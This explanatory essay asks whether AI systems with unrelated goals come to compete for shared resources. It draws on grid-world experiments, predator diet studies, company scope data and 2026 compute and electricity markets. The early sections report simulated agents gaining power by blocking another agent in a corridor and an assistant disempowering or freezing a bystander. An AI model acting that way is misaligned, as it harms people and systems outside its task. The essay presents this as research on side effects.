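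High POWER at these positions does not mean that A would always go on to trap H. A can keep H in the corridor only by staying at the entrance, which means giving up its own freedom to move. In reply to a reader, Harris pointed out that A's POWER was higher when it kept its own options open than when it restricted H's. A gained from having the option to block H. Thorstad reports Gallow's related argument that an agent seeking to preserve its options might lose some by disempowering others, for instance because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

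### What the correlations depend on

The negative correlations in the cases without blocking rest on the assumption that each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards, and vice versa. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, H's POWER would vary only with H's cell, and A's only with A's cell. The 961 joint positions pair every cell for H with every cell for A, so the correlation between H's POWER and A's would be exactly zero.

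A coding assistant and a route planner are closer to this alternative, because the quality of a program does not depend on where the delivery vans are. They would affect each other mainly by using capacity the other needs, which is more like blocking a corridor, so the cases with blocking are more relevant. However, those cases use the same joint rewards, so the figure of −0.45 does not show how much blocking alone would contribute. Some of A's gain from trapping H may come from the reward scheme, since H can do less to change A's rewards when it is stuck in a corridor.

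The order in which the agents learn also matters. On the 3 × 3 grid, and in the maze when the agents could share a cell, H's position made little difference to A's POWER, while A's position affected H's. Harris and Suo attribute this to A's ability to exploit a fixed and predictable opponent. To that extent, the correlation reflects a fast learner's freedom limiting a slow learner's, rather than two equal agents obstructing each other. Two commercial AI systems that developers update every few months would not normally have this relationship. The experiments also lengthened both agents' horizons together, so they do not show what happens when only one agent plans further ahead.

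The two agents occupy the same niche. They make the same moves in the same maze, but differ in their goals and in when they learn. No resource gets used up, and neither agent can switch to a different kind of resource. The experiments therefore test whether unrelated goals are enough to keep two agents out of each other's way in a small space they already share, but not whether two specialists would come to share a space in the first place.

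Even where the correlation is strongly negative, the loss can be small. In the corridor and junction example, moving A to the junction reduces H's POWER by about 4 per cent. The calculation also gives every joint position equal weight, including those that agents following good policies would rarely reach.

Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples", and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. In early tests, the policy that A followed while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly. They also note that real rewards are often sparse, with a few very large ones, rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gladstone AI has released the code, POWERplay, so others can reproduce the figures and vary these assumptions.

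On his website, Turner has added a warning to Stavrianos's post that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a trained system's goals. In his view, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but the system need not end up pursuing them. This matters less for the grid experiments than it would for a language model, because the researchers calculated the best policy for each reward function directly.

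### Greater ability in place of a longer horizon

A later set of simulations used many more layouts and varied what an agent could do rather than how far ahead it looked. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three agents on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and when either reaches it, a new one appears elsewhere. An assistant learns to help the user, and its training does not reward it for helping or harming the bystander.

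The researchers measured the bystander's *empowerment*, meaning how much its actions over the next three steps influence the state that follows. If every action leads to the same result, its empowerment is zero. They compared the bystander's total empowerment with its total when the assistant acted at random, and counted any reduction as disempowerment.

The simulations used four levels of assistant ability, with 100 random layouts for each. The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's current goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

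| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability had no consistent effect. For an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when it could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to obstruct the bystander by accident. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the rate jumped to 96 per cent when it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. They attribute this to the assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant's training assumes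 that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to stop the bystander.

Even a slight reduction counts, so a rate near 50 per cent could arise if the assistant helped and harmed the bystander about equally often. The figures between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to disempower others. The contrast between 27 and 96 per cent is much stronger evidence that the effect of ability depends on the assistant's goal.

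Yang and colleagues examined layouts where the bystander lost the most and found several causes. One assistant, unable to pull a box back, stayed on the bystander's goal. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed it because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

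These assistants have a job of their own, which makes them more like specialised AI systems than agents H and A are. But the bystander still follows a fixed pathfinding method and never learns to avoid the assistant. The shared resource is space on a small grid, where there is often no other way round, whereas a route planner that finds one data centre full may be able to use another.

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

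## Whether growth widens the range of resources a system uses

The agents in the grid simulations shared a small space from the start. Two specialised AI systems may instead share few resources at first and more as they grow, either because each uses a wider range or because both turn to the same few. There is little direct evidence about this for AI systems, but biologists have long compared the diets of small and large predators, and economists have tracked how many markets companies serve. Both comparisons need care because a predator's diet is a list of inputs, while a company's markets are closer to a list of tasks, and the number of inputs can grow without the number of tasks growing, or the reverse.

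### Larger predators and their diets

Larger meat-eating mammals tend to eat more kinds of prey, because they roam over larger areas and can overpower a wider range of animals. Yeakel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Bioenergetic trophic trade-offs determine mass-dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic*, used a mathematical model to work out whether a varied diet benefits predators of every size. (The Cenozoic is the period since the mass extinction 66 million years ago.)

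The model contains a predator, the two herbivores it hunts, and the plants both herbivores eat. Body mass determines how quickly the animals grow, reproduce and die. The researchers calculated the density at which the predator population settles for each predator mass on three diets. On the most even diet, the predator gets half its growth from each herbivore. On the other two, it gets 75 or 85 per cent of its growth from one herbivore. By Levins's measure, these diets have breadths of 2, 1.6 and about 1.3.

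The even diet supported a denser population than the 75 per cent diet for predators of about 57 to 421 kg, a range that includes lions. The 75 per cent diet did better above about 421 kg. The even diet kept its advantage over the 85 per cent diet up to about 668 kg. The largest predators hunt large prey, which reproduce slowly. A second source of food keeps the predators numerous while their main prey declines, and in the model they eventually drive that prey to extinction.

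This upper limit may not carry over to AI systems, since heavy use does not deplete computing power as hunting depletes prey.

Yeakel and colleagues compared their predictions with data on four Serengeti predators (the cheetah, leopard, hyaena and lion), whose range of prey sizes increases with the predator's weight, much as the model predicts. For 33 extinct species, they estimated diets from carbon in bones and teeth, which reflects the plants that the prey had eaten. The pattern was much looser among these species. Some large cats had broad diets and others had very narrow ones, so size seems to have allowed a broad diet without requiring one. The short-faced bear, at about 780 kg, had a fairly narrow diet, as the model predicts, but it was the only animal of that size in the data. Estimating diets from carbon can also make a varied diet look narrow if the prey all graze on similar grasses.

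The answer also depends on which foods one counts. In the model, predators below about 20 kg cannot survive on mammals alone. This fits the observation that most carnivores below that size also eat insects, other invertebrates or plants. A small omnivore therefore has a broader diet than a wolf if one counts all foods, but a narrower one if one counts only mammals.

Greater size can also reduce how much an animal's diet overlaps with its rivals' diets. *Trophic niche segregation in a guild of top predators* (Ramellini, Crepet and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 studies of three owl species around the Mediterranean, covering more than 212,000 vertebrate prey. The smallest species, the long-eared owl, ate the least varied selection of mammals. The largest, the eagle owl, concentrated on bigger prey and took rabbits most often, while the two smaller species shared more of their main prey with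 each other.

Ramellini and colleagues also found that long-eared owls had more varied diets where their range overlapped with those of the other species. The comparison relies on range maps, so it cannot show that competition caused the difference. But it suggests that competition may lead a system to use a wider range of resources even if the system has not grown.

### Breadth without overlap, and overlap without breadth

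Other predators show that a species with a narrow diet can still overlap heavily with species that eat a wider range of prey. Sandoval-Serés, Mbizah and colleagues (2024), in *Food resource competition between African wild dogs and larger carnivores*, identified prey from hairs in the droppings of five predators in Hwange National Park, Zimbabwe. African wild dogs, which weigh about 22 kg, had the narrowest diet of the five, with four antelope species making up about 94 per cent of it. Yet their dietary overlap on Pianka's index was 0.85 with spotted hyaenas, which weigh about three times as much, and 0.71 with lions. Hyaenas and lions each ate 33 species, including the dogs' staples.

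In the Lapchi Valley in Nepal, the species with the broadest diet had the least in common with the others. Koju, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Niche partitioning facilitates coexistence of three apex predators in the Lapchi Valley*, calculated niche breadth on the scale from 0 to 1. Leopards scored 0.28, wolves 0.22 and snow leopards 0.17. But leopards overlapped only 0.09 with snow leopards and about 0.13 with wolves, while wolves and snow leopards overlapped 0.77. (The text of the paper misnames the leopard–wolf pair, but the diet figures in it give a similar value of about 0.12.)

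The leopards ate mostly wild boar and domestic animals, including dogs, and tended to live lower in the valley. Wolves and snow leopards both relied heavily on blue sheep, marmots and musk deer. The diet figures are rough because they come from only 14 snow leopard, 11 leopard and 18 wolf droppings, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.77 is large. Because the three species are similar in size, the study can separate breadth from overlap but cannot show how either changes with growth.

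Overlap varied within Hwange too. Sandoval-Serés and colleagues divided the park into areas by the number of waterholes, which affects how much prey there is.

| Part of the park | Wild dogs' overlap with lions | Wild dogs' overlap with hyaenas |
|---|---|---|
| Most waterholes | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Fewest waterholes | 0.77 | 0.68 |

In the driest area, large grazing animals were scarcer, and lions ate more of the antelopes that need little water. The dogs also hunt these antelopes, and they in turn ate a wider range of prey there than elsewhere, including some species that are dangerous to hunt. Their diet was therefore broader and overlapped more with the lions' diet, but the cause was probably scarcity, since none of the animals had become larger or more capable. The dogs' overlap with hyaenas, however, was highest in the intermediate area.

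A small, specialised AI system could be in a similar position to the wild dogs. Its exposure to competition depends more on whether larger systems also need its few essential inputs than on how many inputs it uses. A route planner that needs only maps and a few standard processors has a narrow niche, but many larger systems may need the same processors. A system that uses many unusual inputs, such as local weather sensors and a private radio network, could have a broader niche and fewer competitors.

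### Companies that serve more markets

Companies have come to serve a wider range of markets over recent decades. Economists call this range a company's *scope*, and usually measure it by counting the business segments in the company's accounts. But these segments are broad, and managers have some discretion over where to draw the lines. In *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, Hoberg and Phillips (2025) instead used the product descriptions that listed American companies must include in their annual reports.

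They explain the method in detail in an earlier working paper, *Scope, Scale and Concentration* (2022):

1. They sorted companies into 300 industries according to the words in their product descriptions in 1997, and compiled a vocabulary for each industry.
2. For each company and year, they calculated what share of each industry's vocabulary appeared in the company's description.
3. They counted a company as active in an industry if this share exceeded a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 2 per cent of all pairings of a company with an industry passed it in 1997.
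4. A company's scope is the number of industries in which it is active.

With 300 industries, the threshold gives the average company a scope of six in 1997. Because the vocabularies stay fixed, new industries do not raise the count. Longer descriptions can raise it, however, since they contain more words from every industry. Hoberg and Phillips checked their measure against explicit statements in the reports that a company served several markets. It predicted such statements much better than the number of official segments did.

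By this method, the scope of the average company rose by 71 per cent between 1989 and 2017. In the later version, which uses doc2vec to represent the texts, the rise is nearly 60 per cent over 30 years. The number of official segments did not increase. Companies that widened their scope tended to buy other companies and spend more on research, but they did not invest noticeably more in buildings and equipment.

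Hoberg and Phillips suggest that these companies put assets they already had to new uses. The companies mostly moved into related markets, which often need similar inputs. To measure how easily a company could make such a move, the researchers used national statistics on 123 industries and 180 types of asset. If two industries use the assets in similar proportions, a company in one can enter the other fairly cheaply, taking on new tasks while its inputs stay much the same.

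Shared inputs can thus lead to a wider range of tasks, as well as result from it. Whether the expansion leaves less for others depends on the input. A company can apply a research result in a new market without using it up, but a factory already working at full capacity has no room for a second product. AI companies have both kinds of input. They can reuse a trained model in a new product at little extra cost, but they need processor time for every customer who uses it.

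Wider scope also affects how to interpret market concentration figures. Traditional measures show American industries becoming more concentrated, but Hoberg and Phillips found no increase after adjusting for scope. Companies can offset concentration by expanding into each other's markets. Suppose four companies each have a market to themselves, then each enters the other three and they end up with a quarter of every market. They now compete in all four markets, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each market falls from 10,000 to 2,500, although the number of companies has not changed.

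Overlap can therefore increase greatly while concentration stays flat. Flat concentration also doesn't rule out other ways of limiting competition. In the working paper, Hoberg and Phillips warn that broad companies may bundle products or make it harder for newcomers to enter.

### General models in specialist work

Robot control is a recent example of general AI models taking on specialist tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

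General models have also overtaken specialised ones in at least one overall ranking. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the top two places in the company's index of robot-control systems in November 2026, ahead of every system built only for robots. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems had come out in the previous three months. But the robots they controlled were still slow, the most capable systems were the most expensive, and most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

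A month earlier, general models led specialised robot systems only in some skills. A report on the RoboColiseum tests (2026) by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, republished by the financial site Wallstreetcn, covered four general models older than the leaders in Playground's index. They beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than a specialised system called Paimon at more complex handling, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one test, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles.

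General and specialised systems can also work together. In tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that researchers had already trained to move the robot. The general model takes over the planning, while the specialised controller still handles the movement. Both need computing power, so using them together can increase total demand for it.

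When a general model replaces specialised ones, systems with different tasks may come to need the same resources. Suppose the coding assistant and the route planner both switch to the same general language model. They still do different jobs, but both now need the processors that run large language models, whereas the old route planner might have managed with ordinary ones.

This will not happen everywhere, because some specialised models remain among the best at their work. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Those comparisons are with other forecasting methods, so they don't show how well a general language model would do if somebody trained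 or equipped it for the task.

Lower costs can also give people a reason to use less capable models. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64 per cent. The cost per task varied nearly a hundredfold between models, and five models each had a score that no other model in the test matched for less money. A laboratory with thousands of easy images could sensibly choose one of the cheaper four.

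These cheaper models are not specialists limited to one kind of task, and OpenAI makes all four. The range of prices may therefore reflect one company's product line more than a division of the market between rivals. It still limits one kind of convergence, because a customer who chooses a cheaper model may avoid competing for the most expensive hardware.

### AI companies in one another's markets

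AI companies have expanded much faster than the firms in Hoberg and Phillips's data. In June 2026, Business Insider reported in *AI Companies Are Rapidly Expanding Into Each Other's Markets* that companies that began with one product were moving into several others. Anthropic and OpenAI had launched coding tools that rivalled those of specialised firms such as Cursor. OpenAI's Codex had grown from a coding assistant into an agent that could answer emails, manage files and schedule meetings. Anthropic had entered the design market, while the design company Canva moved into general AI and office software. Emergent, a start-up that helps people without technical training build apps, had added personal agents.

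Larger technology companies were doing the same. The Information's *Three Charts Show How xAI, Meta and Anthropic Are Entering Each Other's Turf* (2026) covers nine companies that the outlet had followed since late 2024. In the first half of 2026, Meta launched an agent for businesses, Anthropic moved to develop its own chips, and xAI decided to rent out spare servers. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *A New AI Superagent Race*, described OpenAI and Anthropic competing over business agents with established software companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce.

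The need for money explains part of this. Fast Company Middle East reported in 2026 that the leading AI developers had not yet sold enough access to their models to cover the cost of building them. Coding tools were one of the few products that companies would readily pay for. Developers also believed that coding agents could help them reach artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most work. Companies with different products may therefore enter the same market because they all need money, and their tasks become similar as a result.

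Some investors doubt that the expansion will last. Michiel Kotting of the venture capital firm Northzone, who co-founded Shopping.com, recalled in Business Insider that he had expected Google's rival service, Froogle, to destroy his company, but it turned out to be a side project. Tom Sheridan of RTP Global argued that once AI companies have gone public, entering markets where they are "good-but-not-best" will stop making sense. His firm was an early investor in Lovable, a start-up that stands to lose if the large developers enter its market, so he is not neutral. But his argument has some basis, because a company that spreads its staff and computing power over many products has less for each.

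Figures on consumer apps also show that companies can offer similar products in quite different ways. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues at the consultancy Charles River Associates (March 2026), analysed worldwide data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and identified three strategies. OpenAI's ChatGPT relied on a very large number of users. Google offered Gemini free or nearly free to keep people using its other services. Anthropic's Claude served a small group of professionals who were willing to pay.

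| Assistant | Share of daily mobile users, December 2025 | Mobile revenue per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 78.5% | $0.024 |
| Gemini | about 12.5% | $0.0018 |
| Claude | about 0.5% | $0.076 |

Cohen and colleagues also found that the total number of daily users grew after each of 15 major product launches, by an average of 13.7 per cent over 30 days. When Anthropic released a new model in June 2024, for example, ChatGPT's user base also grew. Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share of users fell from 89 to about 79 per cent, but its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

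These results are good evidence that companies can enter the same market without immediately taking customers from one another, but much weaker evidence that launches cause the market to grow. The market was expanding quickly anyway, and some launches were so close together that the researchers may have counted the same growth more than once. The data also leave out business contracts, which are especially important for Anthropic.

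Cohen and colleagues doubt that all three strategies will remain viable once growth slows or investors become less patient. The strategies may already have become more similar. In the data up to December 2025, Anthropic stood out for its focus on text and coding, but by June 2026 it had entered the design market. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described OpenAI's Codex as rapidly catching up with Anthropic's coding tool. Even so, many people in the industry expected several AI developers to succeed.

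AI systems that serve different customers can still need the same inputs. Claude needs processors to answer a professional who pays for it, and Gemini needs them to answer a student who uses it for free. The two users bring in very different revenue, but this mainly determines how each company pays for computing power and does little to remove the need for it.

Expansion can also make data harder to obtain. Business Insider reported that as the large developers spread into more fields, companies that hold large amounts of data, such as Reddit and LinkedIn, were blocking automated collection of it. This also shuts out small start-ups, including some that make sales tools or summarise meetings.

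Some companies that compete for customers also supply one another. Cursor uses Anthropic's models to run a coding assistant that competes with Anthropic's own, so a rival controls one of Cursor's most important inputs. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would offer its models and Codex through Google's cloud service, although the two companies compete in AI models. Google can therefore earn money when OpenAI succeeds, which gives it a reason to host OpenAI's products.

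## Computing power and electricity as inputs that AI systems share

Meta runs AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and it also develops large general models like those behind chatbots. Both kinds of system run on Meta's processors. Outside estimates suggest that this computing power was divided about evenly between them in mid-2025, before Meta made general models a higher priority, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates how much computing power exists and who uses it.

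Meta can settle such a contest through its own budget. Between companies, the competition works through prices and waiting times. If the developer of the coding assistant rents thousands more processors, the route planner's operator may have to pay more for its own or wait longer for them, even though the two share no customers. Wallstreetcn's *The State of AI in Silicon Valley*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For an operator that rents 100 of these processors for a year, the increase would add about $570,000 to a bill of $1.49 million.

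The demand in these cases comes from people. Executives decide how many processors to rent, and they respond to customers and investors. Coding agents come closest to an exception, since they can work for hours and choose many of their own steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But the researchers assign the work and OpenAI pays for it, so this growth is still evidence of a developer's demand.

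### How fast the supply of each input can grow

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It says the main limits on production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies processors with data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processors into one unit. A shortage of either can delay many AI products at once, whatever their purpose.

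Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips from Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Supply from the smaller producers can grow quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

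Chips can also do more work as hardware and software improve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The shortage continues because people use more AI as it becomes cheaper to run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

Data centres take longer to build than chips take to install. A gigawatt of capacity, enough to power a city the size of San Francisco, generally costs more than $50 billion and takes a couple of years or more to build, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a data centre in Memphis that was built in less than four months, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*.

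The scarce resource is often a site that already has a large power connection, permits and equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack used five sites from several developers so that work could proceed on all of them at once. One of those developers, TeraWulf, used to mine bitcoin, which shares no tasks or customers with language models but also needs a lot of electricity in one place.

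Electricity supply grows more slowly than chip production. *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (International Business Times, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. In the agency's main projection, they use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an increase of about 15 per cent a year. The agency projects that electricity use by servers built for AI will grow by about 30 per cent a year.

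Individual developers have grown much faster. The data centres OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled, so more efficient chips offset only a small part of the growth in electricity demand.

OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. Running it continuously would use about 263 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 240 terawatt-hour increase the agency expects in the annual electricity use of all data centres in the United States between 2024 and 2030. The comparison is rough, since data centres do not always run at full power and some of OpenAI's may be in other countries. Even so, unless the agency's projection is far too low, OpenAI will either miss its target or leave much less electricity for everyone else.

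Control over electricity is divided among power producers, grid companies and those who already have a grid connection. Hari Vasudevan, whose company KYRO AI makes software for utilities, told International Business Times that electricity was clearly the bottleneck. He has a business interest in that view, and the article treats power as one of several physical limits.

Skilled staff differ from the other inputs because nobody can own them. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for the researcher Noam Shazeer to return from the company he had founded. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had given some of its computing power to another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026). A shortage of processors can therefore contribute to a loss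 of staff, but companies that have processors can lose staff too. The xAI team responsible for the first stage of model training shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to mid-May 2026, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX Signs Computing Leases Worth Over $70 Billion with Anthropic and Google* (2026).

Experienced researchers take years to train, so in the short run AI companies often recruit them from one another. But Epoch AI finds that these companies spend more on computing power than on staff and everything else combined.

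Capital has so far expanded to meet demand. Investment by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70 per cent a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

Anthropic's projects show how a developer can raise far more than it earns. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy Google chips that Anthropic would lease for five years. Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of it. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 per cent. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion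 for the five data-centre sites, with Google promising support if Fluidstack failed to pay its rent.

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' growth. That conclusion depends on suppliers' willingness to share the risk. A small company without such backers would probably pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all.

### Who owns computing power and who uses it

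OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The table therefore lists ownership and use separately. The figures on use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and those on ownership are Epoch AI estimates, some of them reposted by longform.social.

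| Company | Share owned, end of 2025 | Share used by its leading AI developers, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 17% | no estimate |
| Amazon | 12–13% | no estimate |
| Meta | 11% | 6% |
| Oracle | 5% | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 11% |
| Anthropic | very little | 7% |
| xAI | most of what it uses | 4% |

The shares owned are fractions of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and the shares used are fractions of the roughly 16 million that were probably operating. If only 12 million were operating, which Epoch AI considers possible, every figure in the last column would be a third higher. Estimates for individual developers are also uncertain. Google's AI laboratory, for example, could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

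The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller companies' language models, recommendation systems, image generators, and models for biology and robotics, among other things. Specialised systems therefore already use the same kinds of chips as the leading general models, and they could lose a lot of capacity if those models' demand for chips keeps growing faster than supply.

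Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this could happen. Suppose two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 every year:

Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

Their share of total supply reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so either their growth must eventually slow to match that of total supply, or total supply must grow faster. Epoch AI thinks supply would grow fast enough only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

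Anthropic's spending on computing power and related infrastructure has been growing about as fast as the illustration assumes. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

In October 2026, Clark and colleagues described how executives were stepping in personally to secure computing power and how venture-capital firms were using access to chips to attract start-ups. San Francisco Compute, which rents out data-centre capacity, was searching the world for machines that others had overlooked and, according to Wallstreetcn, found some in old chicken sheds in rural America.

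Smaller companies had to accept worse terms. They had been able to rent processors as needed, but some cloud companies began to demand multi-year contracts with up to 30 per cent paid in advance. A start-up may run out of cash if it commits to too much capacity, or have to turn customers away if it commits to too little. This pressure can affect a company even if no large developer has entered its market.

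Prices are harder to interpret because measures of them differ. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). TMTPost (2026), citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported that between May and November the price of the B200, a newer and more powerful Nvidia processor, rose by 28 per cent for immediate rental, 22 per cent for 12-month contracts and 14 per cent for 24-month contracts. The smaller increases for longer contracts suggest that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease.

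The shortage of computing power may already have begun to ease. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within weeks. The B200 figures compare only May with November, so they would not show a fall from a peak in between. Computing power was clearly scarce for much of 2026, but competition for it could weaken within months if supply catches up or demand slows.

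### Rivals that became suppliers

Anthropic asked Meta for computing power and Meta declined, according to Wallstreetcn. SpaceX agreed to provide it, although xAI's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. According to SpaceX's share offering filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But the notice period limits the firm commitment at any time to about three months of payments, or less than $4 billion.

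SpaceX had spare capacity partly because xAI had moved Grok's training out of one of its data centres, where a mix of processor types made the work difficult, Huxiu reports. The machines were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, so both companies had a reason to trade. In June, Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia processors from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, even though it owns more computing power than any other company.

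The payments may have increased since then. In November, Kitson cited New York Times reports that Anthropic was paying SpaceX around $3.1 billion a month. That would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on all its computing power in the third quarter. Both figures could be right if the payments rose steeply in the autumn, but the amount in the filing is more reliable.

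Similar deals connect many of the other large companies. Anthropic committed at least $30 billion to rent servers from Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest and largest backer. It also agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on capacity from Amazon, which sells its own AI models and is investing at least another $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the value of Anthropic's announced agreements, which cover at least 14.8 gigawatts, though much of that capacity will take years to arrive.

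A shared shortage can therefore lead rivals to sign contracts with each other. It can also increase supply, because rental income gives owners a reason to build. SpaceX plans to invest $74 billion in new facilities in Texas and Arizona.

These contracts have not ended the rivalry. Huxiu reports that xAI spent months using Claude's answers to train its own coding model, and that its engineers kept getting access through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut them off. The last recorded use was in mid-May 2026, the month SpaceX agreed to rent processors to Anthropic. Musk has said SpaceX may eventually take the capacity back. Anthropic therefore depends on a competitor that could withdraw an important input at short notice, and SpaceX depends on Anthropic for much of its revenue.

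### What favours concentration and what limits it

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the economics of large AI models could leave the market with only a few developers. A developer must spend heavily on training a model before it has any customers. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million users must recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million users needs only $10. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model, which may bring in more users. A single model can also serve many markets, so its developer can spread the training cost over coding, design and office work.

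The advantage has limits, because every user also needs processor time. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to run its models. Only the amount used for research and training can stay the same as the number of users grows.

Korinek and Vipra also warn about *vertical integration*, in which one company operates at several stages of production. Google designs chips, runs data centres, develops models and sells products that use them. It could favour its own models when computing power is short, or charge competitors more for computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

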